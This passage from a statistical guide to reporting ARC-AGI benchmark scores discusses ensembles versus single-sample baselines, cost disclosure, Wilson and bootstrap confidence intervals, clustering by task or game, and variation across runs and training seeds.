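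The gap between coverage and score can be much smaller when the system can check its candidates. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents SOAR, a method in which language models write Python programs for each task and learn from their own attempts. Each program votes for the grid it produces on the test input, and its vote is weighted by the share of demonstration pairs it reproduces. With 30,000 programs per task from five models, the top two grids solved 52.00% of the public evaluation tasks and coverage was 57.25%, a gap of 5.25 points, compared with 23.9 for the hybrid. The check against the demonstrations is a likely reason, though the two systems differ in many other ways. Across the paper's models, the gap averaged 9.5 points, so better selection could still raise the score even when programs are checked.

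### Pooled results from several systems

We can also measure coverage across several systems by counting a task as solved when at least one of them solved it. This union has the same limitation as coverage within one system, because someone has to know which system's answer to use on each task.

The best-known example comes from the first ARC competition, in 2020, where the best single entry scored 20%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that 49% of the private set's 100 tasks were each solved by at least one team, and that all these teams used some form of brute-force program search, which tries large numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. They conclude that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 is too vulnerable to such methods to be a useful signal of progress towards general intelligence.

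The union is evidence that about half of the tasks were within reach of some brute-force search in 2020, so a score below 50% on that set doesn't by itself require anything cleverer. But Chollet and colleagues go too far when they also describe 49% as technically achievable in 2020 by combining all the entries. A combined entry would have had to choose among the teams' conflicting answers, with only a few submissions per test input. A better figure for what brute force can score is 40%, which they give as the highest result of any single Kaggle submission using it.

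A union also grows as more systems are added, even if none of them improves. Three systems that each solve 20% of tasks, independently of one another, would together solve 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. All the 2020 entries together solved only slightly more than that, so they must have overlapped heavily or mostly scored far below the winner. Anyone who reports a union should therefore state how many systems it includes.

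Reports sometimes give pooled figures without the information needed to interpret them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) mentions that a large ensemble of Kaggle solutions could score 81% on the private set, while the best single entry at the time scored 55.5%. It does not explain how the ensemble chose its answers, so the 81% could be the score of those answers or the share of tasks that at least one solution got right.

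An ensemble that actually submits two answers per test input earns a score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined their symbolic program AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. AlexNot alone had scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and NVARC 24.03% on the private ones. The combination seems to beat both parts, but the figures come from different task sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Running each part alone on the leaderboard's tasks would measure it.

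Some results lie between a single model's score and a union. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games. They then used a second model, Claude Fable 5, to rerun every game that had scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. They openly state this fixed rule, but it uses the official score to decide which result to keep, and that score depends on human action counts that a player of a new game wouldn't have. Only the first model's score before any reruns avoids using this information to choose between results.

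### What to report

A report on an ensemble should state the number of samples per test input, the selection method, the number of answers submitted and the cost, beside a single-sample baseline on the same tasks. The table applies this to TRM and to o3-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o3 model that ARC Prize tested in December 2024:

| | TRM | o3-preview, larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
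| Single-sample baseline | 29.25% | none (75.7% with 6 samples) |
| Ensemble score | 40.00% | 87.5% |
| Samples | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Selection | most votes | not stated |
| Answers submitted | 1 | not stated |
| Cost | about 32 seconds on one H100 per test input | $4,560 and 57 million tokens per task |

The o3-preview column has no baseline, so we can't tell how much the first six samples had already added. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples raised the total cost from $2,680 to $456,000 and the score by 11.8 points, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved. From then on, ARC Prize required reported results to include cost. Chollet and colleagues explain that a search can always score higher with more computation, so a score describes an approach at a given budget.

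Reports should give token counts or processor time as well as the cost in money. ARC Prize has revised the dollar figures for o3-preview twice as its reference price changed, while the token counts stayed the same.

Without a single-try baseline, a comparison can credit a model with gains that come from its ensemble. Pourcel and colleagues report that the open model Mistral-Large-2 solves 26.25% of tasks with 6,000 tries per task, half of them revisions of earlier programs, while Claude 4 Sonnet solves 20.75% with one try. With a single try, Mistral solves 2.50%. The researchers label the two conditions clearly and explain that they couldn't afford to run the search with the closed models. Their results support the claim that a search with a weaker model can beat one call to a stronger model, but they don't show how the stronger model would score with 6,000 tries.

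The series of baselines in the same table lets readers separate the gains from search and training. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, solved 1.00% of tasks with one program, 5.63% with a vote over 6,000 programs and 14.25% when half of the 6,000 were revisions. After SOAR's training, it solved 36.25% with the same number of tries. Search therefore added about 13 points and training added 22.

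Most of these baselines need no further model calls if the team has stored every answer. The team can compute random pass@1 and coverage directly from the stored answers. It can also draw 10 or 100 of the stored votes at random and recount them to see how the score rises with the size of the ensemble. If a search builds on its own earlier results, as SOAR's revisions do, the team has to cut the record off at an earlier point instead of sampling from it. The untrained 7B model levelled off after about 5,200 tries, so more tries would have helped little.

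### When the ensemble is part of the system

If a model is meant to be used only with its ensemble, its developer can fairly treat the ensemble's score as the only one that matters, provided that the system chooses its answers without access to the solutions and users can run the same ensemble at the stated cost. TRM meets both conditions, so "the TRM pipeline scores 40.00%" is a proper claim. But it is misleading to use that score as evidence for the network's architecture alone, or to compare it with another model's score from a single call.

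Competitions make ensembles easier to compare because every entrant has the same budget. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* give a Kaggle budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. A team that spends some of this on voting has less left for a larger model, so its score reflects that choice.

Outside competitions there is no common limit, so the cost has to be reported with the score. ARC Prize (2025) lists systems built around a commercial model in a separate leaderboard category, "Model Refinements". One of them, by the company Poetiq, has Gemini 3 Pro write, test and correct programs, and it combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq's system raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. A user who can pay 38 times as much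 may well prefer the second system, and the two entries give the scores and costs needed to decide.

A commercial provider may generate several samples behind a single answer without disclosing it, which complicates the choice of baseline. The smallest unit outsiders can test is then one paid call at a named setting. The baseline also has to be a call that customers can make. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it had just released was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so the 87.5% shouldn't be reported as the score of the deployed product.

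## Put a confidence interval on a single score

A score from one run on 100 or 120 tasks needs a confidence interval because another set of similar tasks would have given a different score. The simplest interval requires only the score and the number of tasks. With the result for each task, a team can also account for partial credit and repeated runs.

### The normal interval

For a score p on N tasks, the interval used earlier for coin tosses is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). Statisticians call it the normal interval, because it assumes that scores scatter in a bell curve. The table gives the number of percentage points to add and subtract:

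| Tasks | Score of 10% | Score of 50% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (ARC-AGI-1 semi-private) | ±5.9 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 120 (any ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set) | ±5.4 | ±8.9 | ±5.4 |
| 400 (ARC-AGI-1 public) | ±2.9 | ±4.9 | ±2.9 |

A system that scores 50% on an ARC-AGI-2 set could have a long-run success rate from about 41% to 59%. The range is narrower for scores near 10% or 90%, because most tasks then have the same result.

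The interval already accounts for the randomness of a single run, because the formula doesn't depend on how a system's chance of success varies between tasks.

It does assume that each task scores 0 or 1, whereas official scores include partial credit. Partial credit can only reduce the spread for a given average, so the formula errs on the wide side. A team with task-level results can use s/√N instead, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores. (Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended standard errors of this kind for language models in 2024.)

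The simple formula overstates the standard error more when more tasks receive partial credit. A score of 91.25% on 120 tasks could come from 109 solved tasks, one half-solved task and ten failures, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points, the same as the simple formula gives. It could also come from 100 solved tasks, 19 half-solved tasks and one failure, which gives a standard error of only 1.8 points.

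### The Wilson interval

The normal interval works badly near 0% and 100%. Ten models score 98.5% on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the formula gives each a range of 96.1% to 100.9%, which extends above the maximum possible score.

The trouble is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed score. If the true rate were 93%, scores would scatter more widely than they do at 98.5%, and the formula ignores this. The Wilson interval checks each possible true rate with the standard error that belongs to that rate. It keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. Solving for the two ends gives

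centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N),

with z = 1.96. The centre lies slightly closer to 50% than the score does, and the interval never leaves the range from 0% to 100%.

| Result | Tasks | Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 competition winner | 120 | 24.03% | 16.4% to 31.7% | 17.3% to 32.4% |
| TRM with 1,000 votes | 400 | 40.00% | 35.2% to 44.8% | 35.3% to 44.9% |
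| o3-preview, larger setting | 100 | 87.5% | 81.0% to 94.0% | 79.6% to 92.6% |
| 2026 competition winner | 120 | 91.25% | 86.2% to 96.3% | 84.8% to 95.1% |
| Top models on ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 98.5% | 96.1% to 100.9% | 93.8% to 99.7% |

The two methods give nearly the same interval for TRM's 40% and differ most near 100%, where the best models now score.

Suppose a system would solve 98.5% of single-input tasks in the long run, and we test it on many random sets of 100. It solves every task in about 22% of the sets, and for those the normal interval is 100% plus or minus zero, which excludes the true rate. Across all the sets, the 95% normal interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time, while the 95% Wilson interval contains it 94% of the time.

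*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) supports the same choice with simulations. It compares many kinds of interval for evaluations of 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and subsets of real benchmark results for which the true value is known. It recommends the Wilson interval for the average of pass/fail results, and its software package, evalstats, uses that interval by default.

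### The 2026 winner and the 85% threshold

Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the private set, according to both Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). With p = 0.9125 and N = 120, z²/N is 0.0320, and the Wilson formula gives

centre = (0.9125 + 0.0160) / 1.0320 = 0.8997

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.000665 + 0.000067) / 1.0320 = 0.0514.

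The interval runs from 84.8% to 95.1%.

ARC Prize had offered a bonus of $150,000 for a score of at least 85% on the private set. Chen's system reached that threshold, since 85% of the set's 120 tasks is 102 and the system earned credit for 109½. The lower end of the interval is just below 85%, but this doesn't affect the result because the rule is about the score on those 120 tasks.

The interval means that if ARC Prize wrote thousands of new tasks in the same way and filtered them with the same human tests, the system's average on them could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. A system would need to solve 110 tasks, half a task more than the winner did, for the lower end of its interval to be above 85%. A system that barely qualified for the bonus, with 102 tasks, would have an interval of 77.5% to 90.3%. Qualifying for the bonus therefore doesn't establish a success rate of 85% on new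 tasks, and the rules don't require it to.

A third quantity, between these two, is the average score the system would get over many runs on the same 120 tasks. Its uncertainty comes only from run-to-run variation, which cannot be estimated from one run.

A benchmark score needs a confidence interval when it is used to support a claim about other tasks, such as Faisal's description of the benchmark as a test of a system's ability to solve puzzles it has never seen before. Deciding who gets a prize requires no interval, since every system faces the same tasks.

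"The same kind of task" here means a task from the same source. The interval allows for a different draw of those tasks, but it doesn't cover puzzles from other authors or puzzles that ARC Prize's human tests would have rejected. It also doesn't allow for Chen's system being the best of many entries, which tends to make a winning score a little too high.

### The bootstrap, task by task

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses repeated sampling instead of the formula. We want to know how much the score would vary across many fresh sets of tasks. Since we have only one set, we treat it as a stand-in for the whole population of tasks and draw new sets from it.

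1. Put everything that belongs to a task on one card: the results for all its test inputs, in all runs.
2. Draw N cards at random from the N cards, returning each card before the next draw. Some tasks come up twice or more, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Calculate the score of the drawn set with exactly the same rule as the published score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 scores.
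5. Sort them. The 250th and the 9,750th, which are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, are the ends of the 95% interval.

For a pass/fail score near the middle of the scale, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as both formulas. If a system solves 60 of 120 single-input tasks, all three methods give about 41% to 59%. The bootstrap is more useful when the score involves partial credit, several runs or unusual weights, because step 3 applies whatever scoring rule the benchmark uses. However, it needs the result for each task, so outsiders can't use it on the hidden sets. For those, the Wilson interval is usually their best option.

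The number of repetitions should be large because the redrawing is itself random. *Benchmaxxing Series* (cstorm125, 2026) redrew the questions of a simulated 4,000-question benchmark only 30 times for each of three nearly identical models. The resulting intervals were ±1.58, ±1.60 and ±1.47 points, while the probabilities used in the simulation imply about ±1.3. Thirty repetitions are also too few to read the interval from the percentiles, because fewer than one score is expected below the 2.5th percentile. cstorm125 used the standard deviation of the 30 scores instead. Ten thousand repetitions take seconds on an ordinary computer and require no further model calls.

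### Why the cards must hold whole tasks

The most damaging mistake is to put each answer on its own card. Here are invented results for ten single-input tasks, each run five times:

| Tasks | Correct answers in five runs |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 each |
| E | 4 |
| F | 1 |
| G, H, I, J | 0 each |

The score is 50%, from 25 correct answers out of 50, with five answers for each of ten tasks. If we resample the 50 answers individually, the standard error is 7.1 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 64%. If we resample the ten tasks, keeping each task's five answers together, the standard error is 14.8 points and the interval is about 21% to 79%.

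The wider interval is the right one for new tasks. After the first run on task A, the other four runs add almost no information about how the system would do on an eleventh task, but redrawing single answers counts them as four more tasks. With 100 runs per task and the same success rates, that method would give a standard error of 1.6 points, even though the team had tried only ten tasks.

The size of the error depends on the **within-task correlation**, written ρ. It is 0 if success in one run says nothing about the other runs on that task beyond the overall score, and 1 if every task always turns out the same way. With m runs per task, the correct standard error is larger than the one for independent answers by a factor of

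√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the toy example ρ is about 0.84, and the factor is 2.1.

Real evaluations can be just as extreme. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office work in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. It measured task success on 20 tasks with five runs each, and calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate with the paper's standard agent software, 63%, with an interval of 42% to 82%. Treating the 100 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 53% to 72%, less than half as wide.

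The published interval implies a within-task correlation of about 0.87 for this model, so its 100 answers carry about as much information about new tasks as 22 independent ones. For the other five models, the implied correlation is between about 0.6 and 0.8. On this evidence, Li and colleagues were right to redraw tasks. The wide intervals are also consistent with their finding that the differences among the top five models, which scored between 53% and 63%, were not statistically significant.

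Beger and colleagues' ARC-AGI study, whose exercises test whether a model can use a task's rule in five ways, has a smaller version of this problem. They ran each model twice on 400 tasks and calculated Wilson intervals as if the 800 results were independent. They had a good reason not to report the standard deviation of the two runs, since two equal scores would suggest perfect stability. But the two results for each task are correlated. GPT-5.4 passed 146 tasks in both runs, and this overlap implies a within-task correlation of 0.59.

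| What the interval is about | GPT-5.4's average of 46.6%, plus or minus |
|---|---|
| The same 400 tasks, with new runs | 2.2 points |
| 800 results treated as independent | 3.5 points |
| New tasks of the same kind | 4.4 points |

The pooled interval is too wide for the 400 tasks in the study and about a fifth too narrow for new tasks. The error here is under a point, too small to affect the study's main result, that models score 25 to 52 points lower on the five exercises together than on ordinary ARC scoring. It would matter if the difference in dispute were only two or three points.

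Redrawing runs instead of tasks is also valid, but it measures how much a score varies between runs on fixed questions. In cstorm125's simulation, each model answered the 4,000 questions eight times. Redrawing questions gave ±1.58 points for one model. Building simulated runs, by picking one of the eight recorded answers for each question, gave ±0.81. A third version divided that figure's standard error by the square root of the number of redraws and gave ±0.12. This last interval is wrong because redrawing old answers adds no new data, yet more redraws would shrink the interval toward zero. When cstorm125 used this method to compare a model with an identical copy, he found a difference about 40% of the time.

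A task's test inputs should also be grouped together, because they share one hidden rule and a system that solves one will often solve the rest. If an ARC-AGI-2 set of 120 tasks has the same mix as the candidate tasks, it has about 160 test inputs. Treating these as 160 independent results would make the interval up to 14% too narrow. A team that tests its system on rotated or recoloured copies of a task should likewise treat all the copies as one unit.

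### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap redraws only from the observed results. If a system failed every task, every redrawn set also scores 0%, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A perfect score likewise gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

Without the instructions that explain the services, three of the six models in Li and colleagues' study solved none of the 20 tasks in any run. The table gives each of them a success rate of 0% with the interval [0, 0]. Read literally, that interval means the models could never solve a task of this kind. The Wilson interval for no successes in 20 tasks goes up to 16%.

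A zero-width interval is more worrying when the score counts harmful actions. Five of the six models, again without instructions, took no unsafe action on the 24 safety tasks, and their intervals are also [0, 0]. With no failures in 24 tasks, an unsafe-action rate of up to 14% on similar tasks would still be plausible. Li and colleagues explain that these agents were safe mainly because they could do so little, but a reader who looks only at the table might mistake the zeros for good behaviour.

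For scores at either end, the Wilson formula becomes very short. After a perfect score on N tasks, the lower end is N/(N + 3.84), and after a score of zero the upper end is 3.84/(N + 3.84):

| Units tested | After a perfect score, the true rate could be as low as | After a score of zero, it could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| 120 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

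Scores close to 0% or 100% cause a milder form of the same problem. For the system with a true rate of 98.5%, the bootstrap interval contains that rate about 78% of the time on sets of 100 tasks, no better than the normal interval. Even a set that large contains only one or two failures on average, and those failures provide nearly all the information about how much the score could vary.

The bootstrap is also less reliable with few tasks, because it treats the observed spread of results as exact, and 20 tasks give only a rough estimate of it. The standard correction for an average replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution (2.09 for 20 tasks) and divides by N − 1 instead of N when estimating the spread. For Claude Opus 4.6's score of 63%, this would widen the interval from 40 points to about 44.

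In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, reached 95% coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the number of items grew. The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo describes that limit as partly a judgement, and it doesn't mean that 16 items are enough.

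The ARC-AGI grid sets, with 100 to 400 tasks, are at or above the upper end of the range that this advice addresses. A task-level bootstrap on 120 tasks is therefore defensible for scores in the middle of the scale, where it also agrees with the formulas. Above about 90% or below about 10%, the Wilson interval is safer. For repeated runs on small sets, evalstats includes a version of the Wilson interval, but Arawjo leaves its validation to later work.

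Until then, a simple and cautious option is to average each task over its runs and use the number of tasks, not the number of answers, as N in the Wilson formula. For Claude Opus 4.6's 63% on 20 tasks, this gives 41% to 80%, close to the interval that Li and colleagues published. This method gives a somewhat too wide interval if results vary a lot between runs, because the extra runs then add information.

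A complete report of the competition result would be "91.25% on the 120 private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, one run, 95% Wilson interval for new tasks of the same kind 84.8% to 95.1%." Naming the method matters because the normal interval for the same result would start above 86%. Two such intervals don't settle which of two systems is better, since both systems faced the same tasks and a comparison can use their paired results on each task.

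### In ARC-AGI-3, the unit is the game

The 183 levels in the public set of ARC-AGI-3 belong to only 25 games. Levels within a game share its rules, and a player must complete each level to reach the next. A player who never works out how a game works therefore loses all its remaining levels.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which results on several levels of one game changed together. No frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first in this six-level game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when OpenAI changed the harness so that the model kept its earlier reasoning. Under the official weights, the first level of a six-level game is worth at most 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8%. Going from 4.8% to a full score in this one game would raise the total score over 25 games by 3.8 points.

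The bootstrap for ARC-AGI-3 therefore needs one card per game, with all its levels and runs on it. Zeng and colleagues give GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games as 13.33%. Suppose, for illustration, that this came from five games at 66.7% and twenty at zero:

| Unit | Number | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, treated as independent | 183 | 2.5 points | 8% to 18% |
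| Games | 25 | 5.4 points | 2% to 25% |

The second row uses s/√N and the t multiplier for 25 games, 2.06. The interval is still approximate, because twenty zeros and five high scores are far from normally distributed. With so few games, a report should print all 25 scores beside the interval, which takes one line and shows whether the total depends on a few games.

A perfect total has the same problem as a perfect score on the grids. If a system gets full marks in all 25 games, the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval for the share of new games of the same kind in which it would get full marks runs from 87% to 100%.

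## Repeat the run and measure how much the score moves

A system that scores 50% today may score 47% on the same tasks tomorrow. The confidence intervals for new tasks include this variation, but they combine it with the variation that comes from which tasks are in the set. A team has to run the system more than once to separate the two, and can then tell whether more runs or more tasks would make the score more precise.

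### The variance from tasks and the variance from runs

Suppose every task has one test input, and let pᵢ be the system's chance of solving task i in a single run. Two quantities determine how much the score varies:

- The **task variance**, T, is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. It is large if the system finds some tasks easy and others impossible.
- The **run variance**, R, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is large if the system often solves a task in one run and fails it in the next.

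If the system runs K times on n tasks, the variance of its average score is

T/n + R/(nK).

The square root of the sum is the standard error for new tasks of the same kind. For the same n tasks, the standard error is the square root of the second term alone. More runs shrink that term, but only more tasks can reduce T/n. With one run, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, so the usual formula already covers variation from both the choice of tasks and the run.

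If a system always solves 40 of 120 tasks, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, its long-run score is 50%. The 40 uncertain tasks contribute 0.25 each to the run variance, so R = 40 × 0.25/120 = 0.083. On the other 80 tasks, pᵢ is 0.5 away from the average, so T = 80 × 0.25/120 = 0.167.

| Runs | Standard error, same 120 tasks (points) | Standard error, new tasks (points) |
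|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.7 |

Ten runs on the same 120 tasks require 1,200 answers and reduce the standard error for new tasks by less than a point. A single run on 1,200 different tasks would require as many answers but reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. Official ARC tasks can't be generated on demand, because people have to design each one and test it on volunteers. Repeated runs are still useful for the narrower question of how a system performs on this particular set, which matters when comparing systems on the same test.

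### Estimating both parts from task-level results

If a system solves a task in c of K runs, an unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is

c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)).

The average of this formula over all tasks estimates R. With two runs, a task contributes ½ if the results disagree and nothing if they agree, so the estimate is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. For partial credit, the sample variance of the task's K scores replaces the formula. The variance of the tasks' average scores, minus R/K, estimates T.

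In the study by Beger and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 tasks in one run and 188 in the other. It passed 146 tasks in both, so the runs disagreed on 39 + 42 = 81 tasks. That gives R = 0.101 and T = 0.148. On the same 400 tasks, the score would therefore vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.101/400), or 1.6 percentage points.

This figure probably overstates how much the model's ordinary ARC score would vary. A pass required success on all of the study's five exercises, which magnifies small uncertainties. A model with an independent 90% chance on each exercise passes all five only 59% of the time, and the variance of its pass/fail result rises from 0.09 for one exercise to 0.24 for all five. Beger and colleagues also draw grid pairs for the exercises at random during the evaluation, so some of the disagreement may come from different questions.

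The nearly equal totals don't show this turnover. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 passed at least once, it passed 64% both times. Across the study's five models, this share ranged from 49% for Kimi K2.5 to 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who needs a particular problem solved cares more about this consistency than the total. The same issue arises with coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a code change that passes its tests, but the record doesn't show whether another run would succeed.

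Calculating the score's variation from task-level results assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently within a run. A server failure or a shared time limit can affect many tasks at once, which makes the total score vary more than calculated. Repeating the complete run and comparing the totals would reveal the extra variation.

### Repeated runs on ARC-AGI-2

The largest set of repeated runs comes from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), which tested solvers under competition conditions: four Nvidia L4 processors, no internet access and at most twelve hours. Nguyen and Trinh ran each of nine configurations of the NVARC system two to five times without changing anything, 27 runs in total. Scores on the 120 semi-private tasks had a pooled standard deviation of 1.94 points, with a 95% interval of 1.46 to 2.87. The pooled figure compares each run with the average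 of its own configuration, so differences between configurations don't count as noise.

One configuration scored 33.47, 34.44, 27.78, 32.36 and 32.22 in five runs. The best and worst runs differ by 6.7 points, or the credit for eight tasks. With only one run, the team might have reported any of these scores.

NVARC trains briefly on randomly recoloured and reordered copies of each task's demonstrations before answering. That training differs from run to run, and all tasks share the same twelve hours, so the variation doesn't come only from random sampling of the model's answers.

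At a score of about 32%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points for new tasks. Run-to-run variation, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, accounts for roughly a fifth of the corresponding variance. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the 95% interval only from about ±8.3 points to ±7.4.

*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* reports much smaller variation for its own system on the 120 public tasks. The last column of the table converts each standard deviation into a number of coin-flip tasks. This is how many tasks, each with an even chance of being solved, would produce that much variation if the result on every other task never changed.

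| System | Mean score | Standard deviation (points) | Coin-flip tasks out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, nine configurations | about 28% to 33% | 1.94 | 22 |
| Algorithmic debugging with Gemini 3 Flash | 56.25% | 0.59 | 2 |
| The same with Gemini 3 Pro | 52.29% | 1.05 | 6 |
| The same with GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 29.93% | 0.98 | 6 |
| The same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.08% | 0.37 | 1 |
| The same with Qwen3-Max | 2.77% | 0.78 | 4 |

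The two weakest systems solve too few tasks for their scores to vary much. The stability of the Gemini systems is more surprising, since the models sample at a temperature of 1.0, which the researchers chose to make the programs more varied. They attribute the stability to variation shrinking as the system runs more searches in parallel and repairs its programs for more rounds.

This is plausible, because a vote can turn an uncertain task into a nearly certain one. If each search has a 70% chance of finding the right program, eight independent searches will find it at least twice in more than 99% of runs. Results varied more without repair. Gemini 3 Pro's first programs scored 31.11% in one sweep through the tasks and 27.92% in another, a difference of 3.2 points. The low figures in the table therefore describe the complete system and are weak evidence of how stable a single call to the same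 model would be.

(For four of the five systems, the headline score is higher than the repeated-run mean, by up to about a point.)

### Ten runs of one ARC-AGI-3 harness

ARC-AGI-3 scores can vary more, because a set has fewer games and a single discovery can decide the result on several levels. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and revise their own harnesses and tested each version once on 20 public games not used in the revisions. They then ran one finished harness, written and used by GPT-5.6 Sol, nine more times without changes.

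The ten scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a mean of 48.53 and a standard deviation of 3.99. Any two runs differed by 4.73 points on average. The system completed between five and eight games per run.

Individual games varied far more than the total. The median game had a standard deviation of 18.78 points across the ten runs, and the most variable one had 30.76. If 20 games varied independently, each by the median amount, their average would have a standard deviation of 18.78/√20 = 4.2 points. This is close to the observed 3.99, so there is no sign of a fault that affected whole runs.

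Lehmann and Vahdati chose this harness after seeing its first result, partly because GPT-5.6 was fast to run. That first score, 53.56, was the second highest of the ten. The nine new runs had a mean of 47.97 and a standard deviation of 3.79. These are fairer estimates because they leave out the result the researchers already knew. They still cover only one harness with one model, and the scores of others could vary less or more between runs.

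The repeats did confirm the harness's large improvement. The original version had scored 20.38, and all ten runs of the final version scored more than twice that. The researchers also repeated the evaluations of three series of harnesses specified in advance. These repeats reproduced the direction of one large gain and one large loss but left a change close to zero unresolved.

### Why two runs can't provide a standard deviation

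The sample standard deviation of two runs is their difference divided by √2, which is a nearly useless estimate of how much the score varies between runs. Nguyen and Trinh ran one configuration of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, twice, and both runs scored 26.81. The sample standard deviation is zero, but that doesn't mean a third run would also score 26.81. For GPT-5.4's totals of 185 and 188, it is 0.5 points, about a third of the 1.6 points that the task-level results imply.

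If the true standard deviation is 2 points and scores follow a bell curve, two runs will produce an estimate below 0.5 about a fifth of the time. The next table shows how slowly the estimate improves. In each row, the observed standard deviation is 2 points:

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 to 64 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
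| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 |

Three of the NVARC configurations had three runs each, with standard deviations of 0.70, 1.91 and 2.76. Samples this small often differ that much even when the underlying variation is the same, so these figures are weak evidence that the first configuration is more stable than the third. Even with ten runs, the ARC-AGI-3 standard deviation of 3.99 has a confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.3 points.

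A team that can do only two runs can do better by counting the tasks on which the runs disagree, since every task then provides some evidence about the variation. It can also pool results from several similar systems, as Nguyen and Trinh did, if it is reasonable to assume that their scores vary by about the same amount.

Nguyen and Trinh had too few repeats of their two larger models, so they explicitly assumed the NVARC figure applied to them too. This assumption is weaker when the systems are less alike. Under it, two systems that each ran once on the same tasks must differ by more than about 5.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Five successive changes to the software around a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B moved its score by +5.42, +3.61, −0.97, +0.83 and +6.95 points. Only the first and last exceed the threshold, the first barely. The total gain of 15.84 points is almost three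 times the threshold, so the changes clearly helped together, but single runs can't show what each of the middle three contributed.

### Claims about training need several training seeds

Repeated evaluations measure one trained network. A claim that an architecture or training method works better is also subject to chance in training, because training the same design again produces a different network. The **training seed** is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

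Let s be the number of networks trained with different seeds, each tested K times on the same n tasks. Following the formula in Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, the variance of the average score is

A/s + B/(sn) + R/(snK).

Here A is the variance in overall ability between the trained networks, and B measures how much they differ in which tasks are easy for them. R is again the run variance. A claim about new tasks also requires adding T/n. If a team trains only one network, s is 1, and even a thousand evaluations won't reduce A or show how large it is.

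The evidence in Reveron-Fonseca comes from a small grid-world game, not from ARC. The study trained two network designs, one with memory and one without, on 30 seeds each, and re-evaluated every network three times. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success with 80% probability would take about ten seeds per design, with both designs trained on the same seeds. A cruder yes-or-no measure, whether the network had "acquired" the task, would take about a hundred, because 76% of its variation between seeds came from randomness in the evaluation. ARC systems would need different numbers of runs, but those numbers would also depend on the measure and on how much of its variation comes from evaluation.

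But repeating the training can't show what caused a difference. The network with memory was ahead by 25 points. When a memory-free network of the same size was told the time step, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory on new maps, so most of the advantage came from knowing the time.

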